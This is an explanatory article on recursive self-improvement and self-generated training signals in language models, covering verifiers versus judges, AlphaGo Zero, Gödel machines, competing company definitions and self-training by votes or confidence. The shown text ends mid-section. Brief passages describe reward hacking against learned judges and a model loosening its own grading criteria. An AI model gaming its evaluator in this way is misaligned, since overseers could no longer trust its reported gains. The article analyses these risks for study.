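# Recursive self-improvement and models that generate their own training signal

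## How language models are trained, and who supplies the signal

Recursive self-improvement is the idea of an AI system that improves itself and thereby gets better at making further improvements. It has become a practical question because language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now gain much of their skill at mathematics and programming from text they generated themselves. A model answers the same problem many times, some procedure scores the answers, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody writes a worked solution for the model to copy. Whether this counts as AI improving AI depends on how much of the process the model supplies.

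### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. To produce text, a computer draws one token from the distribution, appends it to the text and repeats. Because the draw is random, the same question can yield a correct answer on one run and a wrong one on the next.

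Training starts with pretraining. Engineers collect an enormous body of text and adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ so that the model gives each actual next token a higher probability, which means minimising the sum of $-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over all the text. The resulting base model continues text plausibly but has not been trained on instructions or rewards.

Engineers can then continue training with the same objective on a smaller, chosen set of texts, which is called fine-tuning. These texts are often demonstrations, or solutions that people wrote for the model to imitate. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, fine-tuned models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family in this way on GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school arithmetic problems for which human workers wrote both the questions and the solutions. A model with 6 billion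 weights solved 20.6 percent of the test problems when trained to write out the steps before the answer, but only 5.2 percent when trained to give the answer alone.

Demonstrations teach resemblance, so an equally good solution in different words earns nothing. Reinforcement learning needs no text to imitate. The model produces several attempts at a problem (an attempt is one answer together with the reasoning that leads to it), something gives each attempt a verdict, and the verdict enters the training as a number, the reward. In its simplest form the update is

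$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\sum_i\,(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(a_i\mid q)$$

where $q$ is the problem, $a_i$ an attempt, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward over the attempts. Attempts that score above the average become more probable, and attempts that score below it become less so. If every attempt scores the same, every bracket is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

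The training signal is the information that determines which outputs a weight update makes more or less likely. In pretraining and in fine-tuning on demonstrations, the signal is existing text, most of it written by people. In reinforcement learning, it is an evaluation of the model's outputs, which can come from many sources.

### Four roles in a training step

Someone or something has to set the problem, attempt it, judge the attempt, and design the training procedure, which includes choosing the algorithm and deciding what counts as success. When people say a model "trains itself", they usually mean that it does one or two of these things.

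In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The task is to find how many cookies each person gets. The human solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, converts that to 96 cookies, and divides by 16 to get 6 each.

The simplest way to train on this is to have the model copy the written solution. The model receives the question and the solution, and the update raises the probability of the solution token by token. The model doesn't write an answer of its own, so there is nothing to grade, and training treats the solution as correct because a person wrote it.

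With an answer key, the model writes, say, sixteen attempts, and a short program compares each final number with 6. In some attempts, the model may misread the question, add 4 and 2 to get six dozen, and end at 72 ÷ 16 = 4.5. Training makes those attempts less likely and the ones that end in 6 more likely. It uses only the last line of the human solution.

Without the key, the training program can still treat the most common final number among the sixteen attempts as correct. If ten attempts end in 6 and six in 4.5, this vote marks every attempt as the key would have. But if nine end in 4.5 and seven in 6, it rewards the misreading and trains the model away from the correct reading.

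The model can also write the question. Suppose it writes a problem in which 9 children share 5 boxes of 18 pencils each. No person has recorded the answer, so it has to be checked by a vote, by another model, or, if the model also writes the problem as a line of code, by running 5 × 18 ÷ 9, which gives 10. Running the code checks the arithmetic, but not whether the code matches the wording of the question.

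| Training on a school problem | Sets the problem | Writes the attempt | Gives the verdict | Designs the procedure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying a human solution | A person | A person (a demonstration) | None needed | People |
| Answer key | A person | The model | Comparison with a person's answer | People |
| Voting | A person | The model | The model's most common answer | People |
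| Self-set problem | The model | The model | Running code, a vote or another model | People |

People fill the last column in every row. Common usage of "self-improvement" doesn't rule this out. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the loop repeats, builds on its earlier results and runs without ongoing human annotation or correction. It allows outside checkers and teacher models inside the loop, so training against an answer key can qualify.

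### Verifiers and judges

It matters a great deal whether the assessment of an attempt depends on a model's opinion. A verifier checks attempts without relying on a model's opinion. It can be an answer key, a test suite that runs a program on known inputs, or a proof checker that confirms each step of a formal proof. A judge is a model that scores attempts, and it can be wrong. Researchers use these words loosely. Cobbe and colleagues trained a model to output the probability that a solution is correct and called it a verifier, but by this distinction it is a judge.

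Their experiment also shows how a judge fails. They sampled many solutions to each test problem and kept the one that the judge scored highest. Accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to about 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide enough search finds wrong solutions that the judge scores highly. Reinforcement learning also searches for high-scoring attempts, so it carries the same risk, which researchers call reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI, a Chinese company, cites this risk in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) as a reason for not using learned judges when training on mathematics and code. The company did use one for helpfulness, where no answer key exists, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking.

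A verifier is exact only about what it checks. An answer key checks only the final answer, so it accepts a flawed attempt at the cookie problem that adds 4 and 2, stops there, and gets 6. The key can also be wrong, although Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2 percent of GSM8K problems have serious errors. A majority vote is not a verifier, because it uses no information from outside the model.

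### What people still do when they write no demonstrations

When a model is trained without human demonstrations, people stop writing the solutions it learns from but keep their other roles. DeepSeek trained its experimental model R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without worked solutions, using only final answers for mathematics questions and test cases for programming tasks. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. But the questions, answers and test cases came from outside the model, and engineers chose the algorithm, wrote the prompt template and decided what earned a reward. R1-Zero's reasoning was also hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek began training the full version, R1, on thousands of samples of more readable reasoning.

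Even the attempts a model generates itself depend partly on people, because its base model was trained on human solutions. Yang and colleagues list web pages, Wikipedia, question-and-answer sites such as StackExchange, public code, scientific papers and books as the usual sources of pretraining text. Worked mathematics is common in such material. R1-Zero's base model could already solve some AIME problems before it received any reward, which is why its score started at 15.6 percent.

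The model needs that starting ability to learn from rewards at all. A model with random weights would produce random tokens, which essentially never solve a competition problem, so every reward would be zero and, under the update rule, the model would learn nothing. Researchers disagree about whether the rewards then add ability or mostly make the model more likely to produce solutions that the base model could already find.

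### The precedent from games

Programs have succeeded at board games after starting from scratch. The most famous case is Go, in which two players compete for territory by placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), no one managed to write successful heuristics for Go by hand, so programs had to learn the game.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 30 million positions from an online Go server until it predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time. The network then played earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. After this training, it won more than 80 percent of games against the network trained only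 on human moves. AlphaGo defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

For AlphaGo Zero, in 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, dropped the human games altogether. The network starts with random weights. For any position it outputs move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and a forecast $v$ of who will win. Before each move a search program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, using $\mathbf p$ and $v$ as a guide, and arrives at new probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$ that usually favour much stronger moves. The program plays according to $\boldsymbol\pi$ until the game ends and the rules determine the result $z$, which is +1 or −1. Training then minimises

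$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The three terms of the loss penalise wrong forecasts of the winner, differences between the network's moves and those the search preferred, and large weights. As the network improves, it makes the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target.

After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and kept hand-made input features, so the match can't show how much each difference mattered. Silver and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by training a network of the same design only to imitate experts. That network was stronger at first and stayed better at predicting human moves,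 but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Self-play clearly outperformed imitation here, but the comparison doesn't show whether some imitation at the start does any harm.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) then extended the method to chess and shogi, with a separate training run for each game. The program, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training on roughly 5,000 specialised chips. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

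The method works so well in Go because the rules serve as an exact verifier. A computer can use them to determine the winner of millions of finished games with very little computation. The AlphaGo Zero team still had to choose the rules carefully. They trained with Tromp-Taylor scoring because the Chinese, Japanese and Korean systems are not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries.

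The game also supplies the problems. The program plays against itself, so the difficulty keeps pace with its skill. Even a game of random moves has a winner, so the program gets a signal from the very first game, whereas a language model with random weights would get none on a competition problem. People still chose the network and the search method and supplied the full rules.

### The case for learning from experience

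David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, co-author of a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to apply this approach to AI in general. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human text that can still improve a strong model, and that progress from imitation is slowing, though they give no measurement of the slowdown. They add that a model soon outgrows any fixed method of generating new data, so the data has to improve along with the model, as it does in self-play.

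Silver and Sutton also argue that relying on human data limits what a system can discover. Human text does not contain theorems that nobody has proved, and when people score an answer by how good it looks, a system cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that as models approach human level, human feedback may carry too little information to improve them further. Silver and Sutton would replace human ratings with "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the system acts, such as exam results for a tutoring system or resting heart rate for a health assistant.

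AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal proofs, is strong evidence that models can learn from training data they generate themselves where a verifier exists. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, it started from human examples. It trained on about 100,000 human proofs, then generated a hundred million more, using a proof checker to verify its work. It reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

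Outside such areas the case is much more speculative, and Silver and Sutton concede that the game-playing systems never moved from closed problems with precise rewards to open-ended ones. They suggest a neural network that combines many measured signals into one reward and adjusts the mix when users are unhappy with the outcome. But such a network is itself a learned judge, and training can exploit its mistakes. Silver and Sutton answer that people can correct a bad reward step by step as they notice the damage, though with no guarantee that the result matches what they want. They also accept that such systems would give people fewer chances to intervene and might be harder to interpret.

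They think the time it takes to gather experience in the real world may slow AI self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero needed about 0.4 seconds per move to generate its experience, but a new drug still has to go through real-world trials.

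## What recursive self-improvement means

AlphaGo Zero grew stronger at Go for 40 days without seeing a human game, but it did not learn to design Go programs. Engineers wrote its training procedure, which did not change during training. Some people would call this recursive self-improvement (RSI) and others would not. They disagree about whether the system's ability to make improvements has to improve too, and about how much of the work people may still do.

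### Machines that design machines

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*).

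The conclusion needs one more premise. A machine that designs better than people can probably improve on itself, since people designed it, but that doesn't mean the next improvement will be as large. If each generation gained half as much as the one before, the total gain would be less than twice the first. The philosopher David Chalmers made the missing premise explicit in 2010. His "proportionality thesis" is that more intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in 2013 about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better a mind becomes when it uses its thinking to produce better minds.

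In a 2007 book chapter that Cunningham excerpts, Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. He wrote that "true recursive self-improvement" would appear only once the AI had reached a significant level of understanding and general intelligence. On that view, a program that makes a few useful edits to its own code is not yet truly recursively self-improving.

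Good's machine builds other machines, while a seed AI rewrites itself. A forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, treats this as the main division. It contrasts "easy" RSI, where an AI creates a successor, with "hard" RSI, where it modifies itself, and suggests that neural networks may be incapable of the hard kind. The difference looks small for language models. Training produces a new file of weights that runs in place of the old one, and that file can be called either a modified version of the same model or its successor.

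*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) makes a more useful distinction between self-modification, self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. Some computer viruses modify themselves by rewriting their code so that scanners don't recognise them, but the new code does the same job as the old. A program that tunes its settings to the computer it runs on improves itself, but its method of tuning stays the same. The improvement is recursive only if the new version is also better at producing the next one.

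### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the most precise early account of a self-improving program. The program, called a Gödel machine, may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful.

The program $p$ starts with two parts. One is an ordinary problem solver, which can be any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher. The programmers also supply axioms that describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, what they know about the environment, the initial code itself, and the quantity the machine should maximise. This is typically the reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

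$$u(s,Env)=E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\;\middle|\;s,Env\right]$$

Here $s$ is the current state of the machine, $Env$ the state of its environment, $r(\tau)$ the reward at time $\tau$, $t$ the present and $T$ the end of the machine's lifetime. The expectation is over $\mu$, a probability distribution of the environment's possible responses.

While the problem solver works, the proof searcher looks for a short program that would rewrite $p$ and a proof that running it now gives higher expected utility than leaving $p$ alone. When it finds both, the machine runs the rewrite. The rewrite can replace everything, including the proof searcher, which makes the design recursive. A better searcher can find rewrites that the old one would have missed or found too late.

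The comparison with "leaving $p$ alone" is strict because, if the machine leaves its code alone, the searcher keeps running and may find something better. Suppose it finds a rewrite that makes the problem solver 10 percent faster. The machine may use this rewrite only if it can also prove that continuing the search isn't worth more. Schmidhuber therefore argues that each rewrite is globally optimal, so the machine can't get stuck with a small improvement that blocks a larger one. The guarantee holds only relative to the axioms and to what the machine can prove from them.

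That last condition makes a Gödel machine pass over some real improvements even with unlimited computing power, because Gödel showed that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that it can't prove. With limited power, the machine also misses every improvement whose proof takes too long to find. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this. He argues that if no proof of a rewrite's value exists, "then humans cannot do much either".

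That reply is hard to accept as a description of how people improve AI. Engineers try a new training method, measure the language model's scores and keep what works, without first proving that the method will help. Testing lets in far more improvements than proof does, but it also lets in mistakes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites experiments by Sun and colleagues on systems that accept or reject changes to themselves. With existing tests, the share of false promotions (accepted changes that were not real improvements) reached 20.7 percent.

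Nobody has built a full Gödel machine, but it is a clear example of a system that can improve the part of itself that makes improvements. People still set the standard of success, because the first rewrite has to count as better under the utility function they wrote.

### Two companies, two definitions

For decades, mostly theorists used the term "recursive self-improvement". It spread widely in June 2026, when, according to the newsletter article *RSI Is the New AGI*, a report on AI-driven productivity at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set off a wave of discussion on social media. In the report, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and continue, "This is called recursive self-improvement. We are not there yet".

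In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal published the same month, OpenAI says that RSI has already begun to appear in current systems. The company uses the term for a situation "where AI development is itself accelerated by AI".

Anthropic says that RSI has not arrived and OpenAI says that it has begun, yet they describe similar workplaces. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, while people still chose which problems to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work in the company's research organisation. People there still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. The companies mostly disagree about the word, which Anthropic uses for a threshold and OpenAI treats as a matter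 of degree. OpenAI's post therefore refers to both "progress toward RSI" and "full RSI", though it defines neither.

In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, Huamani and Ortutay report the same split. They write that some companies count "any feedback from AI on model improvement" as recursive self-improvement (RSI), while others reserve the term for AI that improves itself fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told them that a kind of RSI has gone on for years, because people use one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, described AI that designs its next version, then the one after it, and so on.

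Clark has used both senses. In a newsletter quoted by Cunningham, Clark distinguishes a "maximalist" version, where an AI is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, where AI companies' productivity gains begin to compound.

The maximalist version is about who does the work, and the prosaic version is about whether each gain helps produce the next. Either can occur without the other. An AI could design its successor without help, but the successor could be better at chemistry and no better at designing AI. Or people could set every research direction at a company while each new model helps them build the next one faster. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* includes both in its definition, in which a system becomes able to improve its own architecture, training or code, then uses the improved version to improve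 further, in a "compounding feedback loop".

Automating AI research speeds it up, but progress keeps accelerating only if the AI doing the research keeps improving. Aguirre argues that progress gets faster as AI does more of the research, because AI works much more quickly than people. By itself, this gives only one speed-up. If automation cuts a project from 100 days to 10, the next project also takes 10 days, unless the new model is a better researcher than the old one or runs faster.

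Academic papers use the term loosely too. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 114 studies of self-improving systems in full and found that 90 described their own systems as recursive self-improvement. Only 26 studies claimed that the procedure for making improvements had itself improved.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

Much of this work improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) calls this bounded self-refinement. An evaluator is anything that measures a candidate's quality, such as an answer key, a test suite, a judge or a person. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the process also changes the criteria or the mechanism of improvement, and nothing outside the process stays fixed as a reference point.

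Training against a fixed answer key limits how much a model can improve. However much the model changes, the key's answer to a question about how many cookies each of Beth's friends gets is still 6. Improvement tends to run out because once every attempt at a problem matches the key, the model has nothing more to learn from that problem. If a judge grades the attempts instead, and the model can rewrite the judge's instructions, scores can rise forever because the model can make the grading more lenient. Scores can also rise because the new instructions catch good answers that the old ones missed. Without an outside check, no one can tell which has happened.

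Self-improvement bounded by a fixed external evaluator can still produce a strong system. AlphaGo Zero trained with the rules of Go as its evaluator and beat every earlier version of AlphaGo. The bound is low when the test is easy, but in Go the bound is perfect play, which is still far away.

Chen, Wang and Qu sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what improves and how the improvement is validated. What improves can be the system's behaviour in use, its weights, its evaluator, or the process of AI research. People may review each change, audit the results of a loop driven by an automatic signal, or leave the loop unreviewed. Nearly all the papers fall under bounded self-refinement, mostly with an automatic signal and human audits. The counts are rough because simple rules applied to titles and abstracts did most of the sorting, and one person made the corrections. The sample also leaves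 out AI companies' unpublished work.

The definition of open-ended RSI combines two changes that can occur separately. A Gödel machine can replace all the machinery it uses to improve itself while still optimizing a utility function that people wrote, so it fits neither category well. Chen, Zhu and Zheng avoid this problem by listing each change separately. A system can correct its answer to the current task, or change something that lasts, such as its weights, memory or tools. It can also change its improver, the procedure that proposes and makes changes, or its criterion of success. One system may do several of these at once. A system that is allowed to edit its improver won't necessarily make it better.

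### Five claims about a self-improving system

Chen, Zhu and Zheng distinguish five claims that might be true of a self-improving system whose score has risen, and each needs its own evidence.

A hypothetical programming agent changes itself over repeated rounds. Before the first round, it solves 50 out of 100 problems on a test that is not used during the rounds.

| Claim | What it means | Example (invented figures) | Evidence needed |
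| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better product | The final system beats the initial one | After five rounds the agent solves 60 problems | A test on tasks that guided none of the changes, with an independent grader |
| Accumulation | Performance rises from round to round | It solves 52, 54, 57, 58 and then 60 | The same test after every round |
| Repeatability | The loop produces gains when someone runs it again | Three new runs from the original agent end at 58, 60 and 61 | At least two full reruns, with the spread between them |
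| Improver gain | A later improver makes better successors than an earlier one, from the same start with the same budget | Each improver gets the original agent and one day of computing: the first reaches 52, the one from round five reaches 55 | A swap test, in which both improvers work on the same starting system |
| Compounding | The improver gains themselves grow | The advantage over the first improver is 3 points at round five, 8 at round ten and 15 at round fifteen | Repeated swap tests over a stated period, with the total cost |

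Even the claim that the product has improved can be false when the loop's own signals look good. Chen, Zhu and Zheng mention a self-play study in which a model's judge accepted more and more of its outputs, while accuracy against hidden answers did not change. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, but the robot never succeeded at the task.

A fixed improver can produce a better product, accumulate gains and do so repeatably. For example, a simple script can tune a chess program by changing one setting at random, playing a thousand games between the new version and the old, and keeping the change if the new version wins more than it loses. If the script runs overnight, the chess program will probably be stronger by morning, with the gains building up through the night. Running it again from the original settings the next night will produce much the same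 result. The script itself doesn't change, so even after a year of use it will do no better with the original settings than it did on the first night.

Claims about the improver are therefore the distinctively recursive ones. They don't necessarily depend on the other claims, because a later improver could do better in the swap test even if the agent's own good rounds were followed by bad ones.

The swap test is harder to apply when the improver and the thing it improves share parts. The script and the chess program are separate, but in AlphaGo Zero the network guides the search that produces its own training targets. If the improver is only the training code, it never changed, but if it includes the network, it improved during training, because a new network could learn stronger moves from the late search than from the early one. Researchers therefore have to define the improver before they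 run the test. They face the same choice when a language model trains on its own outputs, and their definition affects whether that training qualifies as recursive.

### A compiler that compiles itself

The compiler, an ordinary piece of software, shows how much the definitions differ. It translates the source code that people write into instructions a computer can run. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions to run faster. Since a compiler is itself a program, it can compile its own source code.

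Call the source code $S$, and let $f$ be the translation that $S$ prescribes. An older compiler, which does no optimising, turns $S$ into a working but slow compiler, $C_0$. Now let $C_0$ compile $S$. The result, $C_1$, is a faster version of the same compiler. It is natural to try once more and let $C_1$ compile $S$. But $C_0$ and $C_1$ follow the same source code, so they produce the same translation, one of them more slowly:

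$$C_1=C_0(S)=f(S),\qquad C_2=C_1(S)=f(S)=C_1$$

The new compiler is identical to the last one, and so is every compiler after it. If $C_0$ needs 60 seconds to compile a large program and $C_1$ needs 40, then $C_2$ also needs 40.

This sounds recursive because a tool for improving programs has improved itself, but it has only made itself faster. By the list of claims, the product is better and the result is perfectly repeatable, but gains don't accumulate beyond the first round. A swap test shows no improver gain, because $C_0$ and $C_1$ turn any given program into exactly the same output, so $C_1$ makes no optimisation that $C_0$ would have missed.

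Speed can matter, though, if the compiler uses the time it saves. Some optimisers search for faster code until a time limit runs out. Give such a compiler an hour per round, and suppose that every doubling of the search yields code that is 5 percent faster. If the first self-compilation makes it 1.5 times as fast, the next hour covers 1.5 times as much searching. This now passes a swap test, since the faster compiler finds better code in the same hour. The gain is only 2.9 percent, however, and the round after that adds 0.2 percent. In general, if $k$ times as much search makes the code $k^r$ times as fast, each round's speed-up $g$ follows from the one before:

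$$g_{n+1}=g_n^{\,r}$$

In the example, $r$ is about 0.07, and the compiler settles at roughly 1.55 times its original speed. If $r$ were 1, every round would multiply the speed by the same factor, and if $r$ were above 1, the factor would grow with each round. A process can therefore have real improver gain and still stop almost at once. To keep going, it also needs high enough returns, which is the premise that Good left out.

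Neither compiler meets Anthropic's standard, because a person designed the source code. OpenAI's wording is much easier to satisfy. If "compiler" replaces "AI", it describes compiler development that compilers accelerate, which happened long before language models existed. Both compilers are also bounded, because the standard of success (the same behaviour in less time) never changes.

### The sense used from here on

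From here on, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system improves itself in a way that also makes it better at producing further improvements. In terms of the five claims, this requires an improver gain but not compounding, and people can take part in the process. "Self" includes a successor model as well as a new version of the same program.

The main reason for this definition is that it separates recursion from ordinary optimisation. A fixed script can tune a chess program, and if that counted, the word "recursive" would add nothing. The definition is also testable, at least in principle, although only 4 of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver compared it with an earlier one from identical starting points at a matched budget. The definition includes some unimpressive cases, such as a time-limited compiler, if one calls that an AI. That seems right, because whether a process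 is recursive is separate from how much it gains, and the size of the gains should be measured rather than assumed in the definition.

Other senses of the term are better for other purposes. Full autonomy matters to Anthropic because how people secure and monitor a system becomes much more important once it can build its own successor, even if that successor is no better at building AI.

OpenAI's weak sense of the term is useful to regulators. The company wants AI developers to report their progress toward RSI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to work out how to measure it. If the term applied only to a fully autonomous loop, developers would have nothing to report until the loop was closed. But if AI assistance halves the time between model generations, governments have half as long to react to each one, whether or not any improver has passed a swap test. Bounded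 self-refinement can also be valuable without recursion. R1-Zero's large gain on the AIME came from training against fixed answers, and that gain is useful to a student who wants help with a competition problem whether or not the training procedure improved too.

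## Self-training on the model's own confidence and judgement

R1-Zero learned from an answer key, but most questions don't have one. In self-training, the model trains on its own outputs and also judges them. The judgement can depend on how often the model repeats an answer, how confident it is, or how it grades the answer when prompted. Nothing outside the model indicates which attempts are right, so it isn't obvious why this should work.

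### Pseudo-labels

The idea is much older than language models. In 1965 Henry Scudder analysed a pattern-recognition machine that was not given the right answers and learned from its own decisions as though they were correct. In 1995 David Yarowsky used a similar method to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words. His program began with a few uses of "plant" whose neighbouring words indicated the sense, such as "life" for the organism and "manufacturing" for the factory. It learned further clues from these, labelled the uses it could now classify with the most confidence, added them to its training examples and repeated the process.

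Dong-Hyun Lee's 2013 paper on neural networks called such labels pseudo-labels. For an unlabelled input $x$, the network takes the class it finds most probable,

$$\hat y=\arg\max_y\,p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

and trains on $\hat y$ as if a person had supplied it. Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio had proposed a softer version in 2004, called entropy minimisation. Entropy, $H(p)=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For a yes-or-no question it is 0.69 when both answers are equally likely and 0.33 when the split is 90 to 10. Their method adds the entropy of the predictions on unlabelled examples to the quantity that training minimises, which pushes the classifier towards definite answers.

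Both methods assume that a classifier's more confident predictions are more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the examples of each class form a cluster, with few examples in between, because a boundary that avoids the crowded regions probably separates the classes correctly. If a cluster starts on the wrong side of the boundary, the same training makes the classifier more confident in the wrong labels. In this older work, some true labels usually stayed in the training set and limited such errors, but the language-model versions mostly train without true labels.

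### Votes, confidence and self-grading

The simplest verdict is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, train a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. For each question the model writes 64 attempts, and a program extracts the final answer from each and finds the most common one, $\hat y$. Then 32 of the attempts go into the weight update, with the reward

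$$r_i=\begin{cases}1&\text{if attempt } i \text{ ends in } \hat y\\0&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The literature calls this majority voting, although the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. In the cookie example, nine of sixteen attempts end in the wrong answer, 4.5, and seven end in the right one, 6. The average reward is 9/16, so each wrong attempt scores 0.44 above the average and each right one 0.56 below it.

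The gains were still large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7 to 83.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, but fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mistral-Nemo's AIME score fell from 0.8 percent to zero. These models had trained on the test questions, so their scores aren't comparable with ordinary ones, but Zuo and colleagues also found gains on tests that the model had not trained on.

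A vote needs answers that a program can compare. Confidence rewards avoid this by using the probabilities the model assigns while it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, call this approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) and their own method Intuitor. For an attempt $a$ of $n$ tokens at a question $q$, the reward is

$$u(a)=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(U\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,a_{<t})\big)$$

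where $U$ gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. In a vocabulary of two tokens, a 50:50 prediction scores 0, a 90:10 prediction 0.51 and a 99:1 prediction 1.61. It makes no difference which token the model favours, and the final answer gets no special weight.

Zhao and colleagues put these scores in place of the answer-key rewards in GRPO, a widely used algorithm that measures each reward against the average of its group of attempts and divides by the group's standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small general model, on 7,500 competition problems. The results, in percent, include two programming tests, LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, although the training problems contained no programming:

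| Source of the verdict | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the answer key, and training on confidence worked slightly worse. On code, training on confidence worked best. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the confidence reward covers all of the reasoning, not only its last line. Their explanation is plausible but hard to establish from a few small models.

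A model can also grade its answers in words. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Weizhe Yuan and colleagues had a model write several answers to an instruction and then score each one in response to a grading prompt. A high-scoring and a low-scoring answer form a pair, and the next version of the model trains on the pairs and produces new ones. The training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

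$$-\log\sigma\!\left(b\log\frac{p_\theta(a_w\mid q)}{p_0(a_w\mid q)}-b\log\frac{p_\theta(a_l\mid q)}{p_0(a_l\mid q)}\right)$$

Here $a_w$ is the preferred answer, $a_l$ the other one, $p_0$ the model before training and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the other, and $b$ controls how close the model stays to $p_0$. This method works for essays and advice, where votes are impossible, but the verdict is now an opinion about quality and has all the weaknesses of a judge.

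In on-policy self-distillation, one set of weights plays both teacher and student. The student sees only the question. The teacher also sees some extra information $c$, such as a worked solution or the error message from a failed program. The student writes an attempt, and training moves its prediction for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid q,a_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid q,c,a_{<t})\big)$$

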